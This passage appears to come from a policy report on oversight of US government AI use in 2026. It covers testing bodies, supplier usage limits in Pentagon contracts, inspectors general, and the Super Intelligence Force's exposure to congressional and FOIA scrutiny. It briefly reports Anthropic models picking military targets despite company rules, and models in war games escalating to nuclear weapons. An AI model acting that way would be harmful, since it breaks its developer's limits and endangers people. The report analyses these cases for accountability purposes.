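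The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the administration's reasons, calling the Biden memorandum outdated and objecting to its "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC counters in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum gives only lip service to constitutional rights. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, is less hostile in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He sees the directive as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on AI that it did not build and could not easily give up, rather than as deregulation.

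NSPM-11 ordered two replacements by 3 September: a policy for AI in national security systems that should match Vought's rules "to the extent appropriate", and an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether officials finished either on time. Until they do, the main written limits are NSPM-11's general principles, the existing weapons directive and whatever rules individual agencies have kept or written.

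Those rules vary a good deal. The 2023 weapons directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Patel points out that it does not define what is appropriate or specify who answers if a system breaks the laws of war. Homeland Security's directive covers its intelligence offices and national security systems, and includes the new waiver power. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a narrow but definite rule that the Pentagon has adopted. Since 8 September, a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to code that is critical to safety or security.

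A new policy modelled on Vought's could bring impact assessments and independent reviewers into intelligence agencies. But NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex, so outsiders will not be able to tell how much of the policy the annex modifies.

### What inspectors general can do

If an agency's own reviewers fail, inspectors general are likely to be the next to find out. Congress created them in 1978 to audit departments and investigate fraud and abuse from the inside. They can demand a department's records and subpoena documents from its contractors. They report to Congress as well as to the head of the department. In the benefits example, an inspector general could obtain the test results, the supplier's emails and the file the deputy secretary signed.

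An inspector general's power lies mainly in publishing findings, because the office cannot order a department to switch off an AI system. In January 2025, for example, the inspector general for Homeland Security reported that the department had begun to govern its AI but needed to do more to ensure staff used it appropriately. At the Pentagon and a few other departments, the secretary can block an inquiry on national security grounds, but must explain the decision to Congress.

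In January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including those for the Pentagon and for Veterans Affairs. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, but he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

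After the dismissals, career staff kept the inspector general offices running under acting heads. The Pentagon's office investigated Hegseth for sending details of a military strike from his personal phone. Its report in December 2025 found that he had broken department policy and could have endangered troops, but he kept his job. So the dismissals did not stop the inspectors' work, at least at the Pentagon. But an acting head who wants the permanent post now has a good reason to be careful, and outsiders cannot count the inquiries that an inspector general decides not to open.

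### The testing centre that moved towards the White House

Reviewers and inspectors need technical evidence about the models themselves, and few agencies can produce it. CAISI, a Commerce Department centre set up under Biden, tests frontier models and can provide this evidence. It does not approve deployments, but an agency that distrusts a supplier's claims has few other places to turn. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers often gave it versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that its staff could see what a model could do without them. It was also working with the General Services Administration on ways for agencies to evaluate AI.

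The centre's troubles had begun in April, when the White House forced out its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and White House officials then told it to take the announcement down. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

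Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. According to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, the head of the centre's parent institute took over as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). About six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White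 House office. Both Cairncross and Kratsios hold posts that require Senate confirmation, so Congress has a customary claim on their testimony. But an informal reporting line may leave no record of what they asked the testers to do.

Critics reasonably fear that political officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. But the White House also reasonably replies that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had kept the testers too far from its decisions. Independence had not brought the centre much influence. In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the centre seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over. No one in government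 or at the companies is legally required to listen to the centre.

Supporters of the move hope that testers who work near the president will get a hearing and perhaps more money, but in November the centre's budget was still $10 million a year. Its public reports had already ended, which makes the critics' fear very hard to test. If the centre finds a dangerous flaw in a model and the White House deploys it anyway, no outsider can compare the finding with the decision. Some results can reasonably be kept secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But the centre had published assessments before, and officials could withhold the dangerous details and still publish the rest.

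### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISSI with more than three times the staff. Its funding is almost six times CAISSI's according to Transformer, and about eight times according to the Associated Press. Neither has the power to regulate companies.

The British institute is also close to political power. It is part of a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser as well. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. The institute does not appear to have been ruined by these ties, which suggests that access to the head of government is not enough to ruin a testing body.

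Yet the institute has continued to publish. In December 2025 it released a report on trends across more than 30 models it had tested, and it gives away its testing software so that others can run similar checks. Some of its findings also appear in companies' safety documents. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from the American centre, according to Transformer. The comparison may be unfair to the American centre, which could have reported flaws privately or in classified form. But the institute's record shows that a government tester can work with intelligence officials and still let the public see some of what it finds.

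The British arrangement depends more on habit and goodwill than on law. Companies give the institute access voluntarily, and a new prime minister could tell it to stop publishing, much as Cairncross told its American counterpart. The institute cannot stop a British department from using a model that did badly in its tests. But if it has published the result, members of parliament can ask the minister why the department went ahead.

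## The case for limits set by the supplier

Unlike the British institute, the company that builds a model can refuse to sell it for a particular purpose. People who defend such refusals, but don't want companies to run wars or benefits offices, argue that a developer knows best what its model cannot do reliably, and that a company is free to choose what it sells. They also think a refusal is useful where the law lags behind the technology, because officials then have to argue in public for a use they would rather not discuss.

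### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each of the company's two bans in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). His argument about autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracies and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he doubted that Claude was reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and he thought the guardrails they would need did not yet exist. He had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted. A ban on these grounds could end once the models improve.

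Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that the law lets agencies buy Americans' personal data without a warrant. A single phone location reveals little, but a model can combine millions of such records into a picture of anyone's life. He thinks this is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

The same day, according to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military had no interest in it, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He and Amodei probably meant different things by those words, since Amodei was worried about surveillance that he believed was legal. If they had meant the same things, the bans would not have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do.

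AI companies have a stronger claim to expertise on weapons than on surveillance. Their engineers may know how often a model mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, but they have no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should give up. Even their ability to foresee technical risks is disputed. In its 2025 contracts with AI companies, the Pentagon credited them with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and asked them to predict the dangers of their next models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called that claim dubious, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. In November the evaluation firm Vals AI found that Anthropic's latest models would often pick out military targets on request, despite the company's rules, as NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reported.

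In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues call the two bans quite minimal. The bans presumably allow mass surveillance of foreigners, and perhaps targeting software that leaves the final decision to a person who has little time to question it. Anthropic's public usage policy sets wider limits for ordinary customers, forbidding them to design weapons or build fire-control software. In November Emil Michael complained on CNBC about terms of this kind, asking who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

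### Keeping a person who can answer

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued during the dispute that removing Anthropic's limits would also remove accountability. It reasoned that if AI makes the judgements about war and peace, military officials, the Pentagon and the president are no longer responsible for them. It cited war games in which models including Claude and ChatGPT faced a crisis between two nuclear powers and resorted to nuclear weapons almost every time, an outcome that cautious officials had avoided in past crises.

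This argument overlooks that a commander with the right to every lawful use, which Hegseth demanded, can still leave every decision to fire to a person. Delegating to a model doesn't excuse an official under Dennis Thompson's criteria either, since an officer who lets an unreliable model choose targets should expect mistakes.

Cato's argument is stronger on accountability after a mistake. An investigator can ask a lieutenant why she fired at a particular truck, and a court martial can punish her if she had no good reason. Nobody can question or punish a model in that way, so the investigator faces the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) also treats the person in the "kill chain", the series of decisions before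 a lethal strike, as a protection for democracy. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would keep in place a person who could refuse an order or later explain why they obeyed it.

### Unelected, commercial and easy to replace

In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) agrees with both bans but, like Leamer and Luckey, wants such choices left to people voters can remove from office. He accepts that Anthropic has a legal right to set terms for its services, but thinks limits on the government belong in public law.

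Companies also have to make money. On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published a weaker version of its policy on when to hold back dangerous models. Jared Kaplan, one of its executives, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Gantt expected a stock market listing to put similar pressure on the Pentagon bans. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its public shareholders may now ask what the bans cost.

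Anthropic has kept its limits so far, and puts the resulting loss of business in the billions of dollars, though no court has confirmed the figure. Its refusal to drop them also won it customers, since a boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Commercial interest can therefore favour a limit for a while, but that is not a good reason to rely on it.

Scott Rutter, a retired army officer, makes a harsher charge in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He calls Anthropic's position "risk management dressed as moral philosophy" because the company was willing to allow missile defence and cyber defence, and the military used Claude in the Iran campaign. But Amodei never claimed to oppose military work, and a company can consistently support a war while thinking its product unfit to pick targets on its own.

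Rutter also argues, as Rozenshtein does, that if one company refuses to supply something, another will. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of Hegseth's post about Anthropic. By 1 May, eight companies had agreed to put their technology on classified networks.

The complaint that unelected directors can veto government decisions is weaker if the Pentagon can easily buy from another supplier, because Anthropic has then only declined a sale. Anthropic had more power than that in February because Claude was the only model on some of the Pentagon's classified systems. A supplier's limit is most effective when the government has no other supplier, which is also when the limit is hardest to justify democratically.

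A supplier's refusal can still make it more embarrassing for rivals to accept. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and after several days of criticism OpenAI negotiated stricter wording on surveillance. Members of Congress introduced six bills on military AI within months, though they may have had other reasons too.

Gantt thinks private limits usually reduce the pressure for legislation. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted the bans, voters would have learned nothing about its plans and no committee would have held a hearing. He points out that Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978 only after investigators had exposed domestic spying. The history of the bans partly supports him, because they gave Congress no reason to act while the Pentagon accepted them.

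### Regulation by contract

The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls this way of making rules "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). Unlike a statute, a contract binds only the parties that signed it. If Anthropic's agreement forbids a use and xAI's does not, an officer can switch to xAI's model. Anthropic's agreement may not even govern how the military uses Anthropic's own model, if soldiers reach it through another contractor's software under separate terms.

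A supplier's limits are slow to enforce. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects to how the government is using its product must usually keep supplying it and claim compensation later. Many of the AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. Those might include a right to withdraw, but by the time the supplier uses it, the surveillance or strike it objects to has already happened.

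The parties can also change the rules without asking anyone else. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance terms within three days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change in an internal memo he posted on X. That change tightened the limits, but a later one could loosen them as quickly. Anthropic calls its public usage policy a "living document", although it gave customers a month's notice of a 2025 revision, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. The public has no right to such notice when a classified contract changes.

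Suppliers may soon be able to negotiate fewer limits on how their systems are used. By March the General Services Administration had drafted a clause for civilian contracts that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Under it, the company that supplies the benefits department's fraud detector could not require that a person read each file before the department stops payments.

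### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI has published more of its Pentagon terms than its rivals have. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three flat prohibitions: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language printed below them is more conditional, forbidding the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes that policy, and Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) notes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war.

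OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from Supreme Court precedent and a standard contracts treatise that OpenAI is probably wrong. The published text gives them some support, because it dates the Pentagon's weapons directive to January 2023 in a sentence about testing but gives no date for the law and policy mentioned in the ban.

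The March amendment goes further than existing law in one respect, by prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans even with data the Pentagon has bought. Such tracking was one of Amodei's main worries. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, and a former Pentagon official described the wording to The Intercept (2026) as a "get out of jail free card". If an analyst asks for a foreign suspect's contacts and the model profiles 40 Americans among them, the Pentagon could call that incidental.

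OpenAI also says the Pentagon assured it that Defense Department intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the models without a new agreement. That assurance does not appear in the contract language OpenAI published. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe it was in the contract, though he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

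OpenAI relies more on technology than on contract wording. Its models run in data centres rather than on weapons, behind filters that the company controls, and its cleared staff work alongside the government. Tillipman thinks the filters may be the best protection available, because they can block a forbidden use as it happens. Yet in a January memorandum, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models without usage policies that limit lawful military work, and it is unclear whether the filter or the memorandum would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful request. The Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says it rejected that wording, and the signed contract does not contain it.

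Google's terms are classified, so outsiders know them only through leaks to the news site The Information. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes a clause saying the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI claims full discretion over its own. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

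| Supplier | Stated limits | Beyond existing law? | Who interprets them | If the Pentagon breaks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | No mass surveillance of Americans; no fully autonomous weapons | Yes | Anthropic wanted a say; the Pentagon refused | Exact terms not public |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control | Yes on purchased data, otherwise mostly no | The Pentagon, though OpenAI's filters may block a use | OpenAI may end the contract |
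| Google | Neither use is "intended"; weapons need "appropriate" oversight | Unclear | The government; Google has no veto | Not public |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | None public | Unknown | Unknown | Not public |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Reflection | None public beyond "lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown | Not public |

In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms of the eight agreements announced in May. She wanted to know how xAI's terms differed from the others', and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language than it offered Anthropic. She wrote that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing except that the contracts allow lawful operational use on classified systems. Biddle (2026) reported in September, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, that a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information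 Act had since produced more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. Of the contracts released by then, only OpenAI's covered classified networks.

### A constraint or a form of accountability

A limit in a contract is not accountability by Bovens's definition, because it restricts what officials may do without making them explain what they did. Anthropic's bans were of this kind, since the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no right to question a commander afterwards. Michael said the company wanted a phone call before any exception, but even then officials would have been asking for permission, not explaining something they had already done.

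OpenAI's arrangement has more of the elements. Its staff and filters may reveal a forbidden use, and the company can impose a consequence by ending the contract. But the published terms do not oblige the Pentagon to answer OpenAI's questions, and Altman told his employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". The company does not claim to be a forum. In its principles for national security work, published in July, OpenAI states that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body".

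A supplier could be more useful by reporting what it sees than by setting limits. If OpenAI's cleared engineers saw the Pentagon use a model to track Americans and reported it, an inspector general or an intelligence committee could question officials and judge their answers. The published terms do not provide for such a report. Anthropic's bans led officials to explain themselves in court only because Hegseth tried to remove the bans. While the bans were in force, nobody outside the government could check whether it was obeying them.

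## Can the advisers be identified and questioned?

If a supplier did report a misuse, somebody in government would still have to answer for it. Many of the officials and advisers who now shape federal AI policy belong to the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that President Trump announced on Truth Social on 4 October 2026. His post set no timeline and gave no indication of the group's authority, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* Reporters have since identified its members and roughly what it does, but it is less clear whether anyone outside the White House can make them explain their advice.

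### Who is on the Force

Politico reported that several influential Republican senators had no warning of the announcement, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. The first details came from a leaked charter, which N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* summarised. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. His vice chairs are Emil Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management.

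According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are also members, as is Scott Bessent, whom Carter named in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Two outsiders are advisers but not members. Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush, advises on national security, and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser until March, on technology.

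The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends on 12 February 2027, or on 1 February if it began with Trump's announcement. By then the Force must give Trump and Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, a report on AI risks that also covers civil liberties and the dangers of regulating too much. Wiles, whose post doesn't require Senate confirmation, may extend the Force or move its functions to another agency. None of the reported terms requires anyone to publish the report or send it to Congress.

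Some of the evidence will come from the president's outside council on science and technology, which Sacks co-chairs. The Force asked the council to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead a risk study. He presumably meant this one. So an outsider will prepare much of what the officials read before they make their recommendations.

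### What it may decide

The Force can decide very little. It mainly advises the president, and it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Clayton is considering a requirement that AI companies report incidents, but the Force can only recommend one. He has also said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would be responsible for any enforcement. Nothing reported so far gives the Force the power to approve or stop a government deployment, and most of its work concerns what companies' models do.

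It has divided that work into committees. Michael's committee is designing a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other failures, Kupor's deals with critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's deals with law enforcement. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, oversee the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September. On 3 December the Force's leaders and the companies set deadlines for the accord. The companies should hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) adds that an independent oversight committee should meet by 31 January. Companies wouldn't break the law by missing these deadlines, because the accord isn't legally binding.

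Yet the members have a great deal of power in their other jobs. Suppose they agree over lunch that the government should use a new model to hunt for foreign hackers. Hegseth can order the Pentagon to adopt it, and Clayton can press the intelligence agencies to do the same, without the Force having decided anything. Each order would be signed, but there might be no record outside the White House of the conversation that led to it.

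In October the Force's leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A purely advisory body could not carry out that threat, but Ferguson can open an investigation. Since 5 November the Justice Department has also had its own AI task force, which works with Clayton (Engadget, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

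### Clayton's two jobs

The Senate Intelligence Committee questioned Clayton on 15 July, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). The Senate then confirmed him as director of national intelligence. Senators could not have asked how he would run the Super Intelligence Force, because it did not yet exist. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which are far from espionage.

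If the intelligence committee asks Clayton how spy agencies use a frontier model, he would find it hard to refuse to answer. A statute defines his duties, Congress funds his office, and directors customarily testify every year on threats to the country. But if another committee asks why the Force advised against a reporting law, he can say he was acting as the president's adviser. The committee could still ask him in public, but it may never get to do that with Wiles.

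The double role has a precedent in Henry Kissinger, who was both national security adviser and secretary of state from 1973 to 1975. He testified to Congress as secretary, so senators could question him about foreign policy, although he could still withhold what he had told the president.

### Privilege and the claim of immunity

Executive privilege is the president's power to keep certain communications from Congress, the courts and the public. The Constitution doesn't mention it, but in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) the Supreme Court accepted that it has a constitutional basis because presidents need candid advice. The Court still ordered Richard Nixon to hand over his tapes for a criminal trial. It expressly left open how the privilege applies when Congress demands information.

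The D.C. Circuit set some limits on the privilege in 1997, in a case about a criminal investigation of a former agriculture secretary. It held that the privilege covers advice that close White House advisers and their staff prepare for the president, but not the work of officials in the departments. If an adviser also has other government powers (a "dual hat"), the government has to prove that a given communication was part of advising the president.

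Clayton and his three vice chairs all fit that description. Under the 1997 ruling, a memo in which Clayton tells Trump that a model is dangerous would probably be privileged. An email in which he tells an intelligence agency to start using the model probably would not, though the agency might try to withhold it on other grounds, such as classification. The court said it was not deciding how the privilege applies to Congress, so a congressional committee could only argue from the ruling by analogy.

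The Justice Department argues that Congress cannot force the president's closest advisers to appear at all. This would give them broader protection than privilege, which lets a witness decline to answer a question. William Rehnquist, then a department official and later the chief justice, set out this position in a 1971 memorandum. He reasoned that such advisers are virtually an extension of the president, whom Congress cannot summon whenever it likes. The department later extended the claim to former advisers.

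Courts have tested that claim twice. In 2007 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Harriet Miers, a former White House counsel, about the dismissal of several federal prosecutors. President Bush told her not to appear. In July 2008 Judge John Bates, whom Bush had appointed, ruled that she had to attend and could then claim privilege in response to specific questions. He found no earlier court decision that supported absolute immunity, but noted that the case did not involve national security or foreign affairs, where such a claim might be stronger. Those subjects cover many of the government's most dangerous uses of AI. The government appealed, and in 2009, after Bush left office, the parties settled and Miers gave a private interview.

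The second case took just as long. In April 2019 the same committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, about Trump's conduct during the investigation into Russian election interference. Trump told him not to testify. Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson ruled that November that McGahn had to appear. The appeals court then spent a year considering whether the House could bring the case. McGahn gave an interview in private in June 2021, when Joe Biden was president, and the committee published the transcript a few days later.

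Despite the long litigation, no appeals court has decided whether advisers have absolute immunity. Two trial judges have rejected it, but their rulings do not bind other judges. In August 2020 the full D.C. Circuit held that the House had suffered the kind of injury that allows it to sue. Three weeks later a panel of the same court ruled that no law authorised this kind of lawsuit. The full court agreed to reconsider that ruling, but the parties settled first.

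Other ways to enforce a subpoena are also limited. A statute lets the Senate sue to enforce one, but not against an executive official who refuses on the government's behalf. Either chamber can ask the Justice Department to prosecute a witness for contempt, but the department's policy is not to prosecute officials who follow a president's claim of privilege.

Rice and Sacks have a weaker claim than Wiles to refuse to appear, at least for questions about their work for the Force, because neither is on the White House staff. In 2021, a House committee subpoenaed Steve Bannon about the Capitol riot, which took place more than three years after he left the White House. He refused to appear, a jury convicted him of contempt, and he served four months in prison. But the Justice Department brought that case under Biden. In 2025, under Trump, it stopped defending a similar conviction of Peter Navarro,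 another former adviser.

### What Congress had asked by December

By early December, Congress had made little formal use of these powers over the Force. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked congressional authorisation, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Congress appears to have held no public hearing on the Force itself.

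This may change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and can issue subpoenas without Republican votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies, federal surveillance tools and the White House's ties to the industry. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that there will be many subpoenas.

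It is less certain who will question the advisers. The Force deals with intelligence, weapons, consumer protection and the power grid, which fall to different committees. A select panel on AI could solve this, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled one out in October. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

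The new committees will have only a few weeks before the Force's term ends. A cooperative witness could testify in that time. If Wiles or Sacks refused and a committee sued, the cases of Miers and McGahn suggest it would get answers around 2029, after Trump has left office.

### Getting hold of the records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. But in 1980 the Supreme Court held that the president's immediate staff, and White House units whose only job is to advise him, do not count as agencies under the act.

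The closest precedent for the Force is a task force on cutting regulation that Ronald Reagan set up in 1981. Vice President George H. W. Bush chaired it, and its members included cabinet secretaries, who had considerable power of their own. The D.C. Circuit still ruled in 1993 that the task force was not an agency, because it had no separate staff and could not give orders independently of the president. A court would probably treat the Force's files the same way.

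A requester could try to prove that the Force does more than advise. Opponents of the Department of Government Efficiency tried this in 2025 and won a court order for internal evidence. The Supreme Court sent the order back to be narrowed because a body's status "cannot turn on the entity's ability to persuade". On that view, someone whose every suggestion becomes policy is still only an adviser, so requesters cannot get his files.

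Reporters can do better by requesting records from the members' own departments. Michael's emails at the Pentagon are agency records, and so are Kupor's at the Office of Personnel Management. The departments can black out classified material and internal deliberation, and the White House may claim that some of the records belong to it. But even a heavily redacted email can show who wrote to whom and when.

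White House files stay closed much longer. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the public can start requesting them five years after a president leaves office, and the president can withhold confidential advice for up to 12 years. For Trump's second term, those periods end in 2034 and 2041.

Congress passed a separate law for outside advisers in 1972, the Federal Advisory Committee Act. It normally requires a committee that advises the president or an agency to have balanced membership, meet in public and make its papers public. The law exempts groups made up wholly of federal officials, so whether it applies can depend on whether an outsider who attends counts as a member.

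The outcome of the fight over Dick Cheney's energy task force depended on that question. In January 2001 George W. Bush asked Cheney, his vice president, to lead a group of cabinet officers in writing an energy policy, which they finished in less than four months. Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued for the records, arguing that energy executives had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. Congress's auditor sued separately to learn whom the task force had met, and a judge ruled in 2002 that the auditor had no right to bring the case.

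The Supreme Court sent the other lawsuit back in 2004 and told the D.C. Circuit to weigh the burden on the presidency. A year later the D.C. Circuit ruled for Cheney. It held that an outsider, even one who attends every meeting and drafts the report, counts as a member only if the president has given him a vote, or a veto if the group works by consensus.

By that test, the law probably doesn't cover the Force despite Rice's and Sacks's involvement, since the charter reportedly gives them only an advisory role. If the charter gave either of them a vote, the Force would have to meet in public. Under this rule, a president can easily avoid disclosure by involving outsiders as deeply as he likes without letting them vote.

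By contrast, most of the science council's members come from outside government, and the council has long operated under the 1972 act. A small working group can draft the risk study in private, but the council should then discuss it at an open meeting, except for classified parts. If that happens, the study led by the outsider will be easier to examine than anything the Force's officials write.

### A post created by statute

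Congress has had this problem before with another White House technology adviser. For years the White House had a cybersecurity coordinator who served at the president's pleasure, but in 2018 Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, abolished the job. Congress replaced it with a national cyber director, whom the Senate must confirm, through a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021. Trump had vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to the post, and Congress overrode him. Cairncross has held the post since August 2025.

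| | National cyber director | Informal AI "czar", such as Sacks until March | Clayton as chair of the Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President, with a Senate vote | President alone | President alone; the Senate confirmed him for a different job |
| Budget | A line of its own that Congress sets | Shared White House funds | No separate budget reported |
| Records | Office takes information requests, with exemptions | Closed for years | Force's files probably closed; departments' copies can be requested |
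| Testimony | Expected | Rare; the Justice Department claims immunity | Expected on intelligence, open to dispute on the Force |
| Who can end the job | Congress, though the president can dismiss the holder | President | President; Wiles can move the Force's work elsewhere |

Congress can use the budget to cut one office without cutting funds for the whole White House. In 2011 it tried to defund four of Barack Obama's czars, including those for health reform and climate change. Obama signed the spending law but said he would not let it stop him from getting advice.

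A statute also has drawbacks. The first cyber director left in February 2023, and acting directors ran the office until the Senate confirmed a successor that December. A president who needs advice on a new model next week cannot wait that long. Confirmation also doesn't guarantee an explanation. When Cairncross stopped the testing centre's reports, members of Congress at least had a confirmed official to question, but two months later they were still asking why he had done it.

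### How Britain handles special advisers

British ministers appoint special advisers, who are temporary civil servants free to give political advice. The government publishes their names every year. Their code of conduct bars them from authorising spending or managing permanent officials. Tony Blair let two of his advisers give orders to civil servants, but his successor, Gordon Brown, withdrew that power in 2007.

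Ministers answer to parliament for their advisers. Under government guidance, they also decide who gives evidence to a select committee on their behalf, so a committee that asks for an adviser may get the minister instead. The Freedom of Information Act covers the prime minister's office, which makes it broader than its American counterpart. Officials can withhold policy advice, but usually only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

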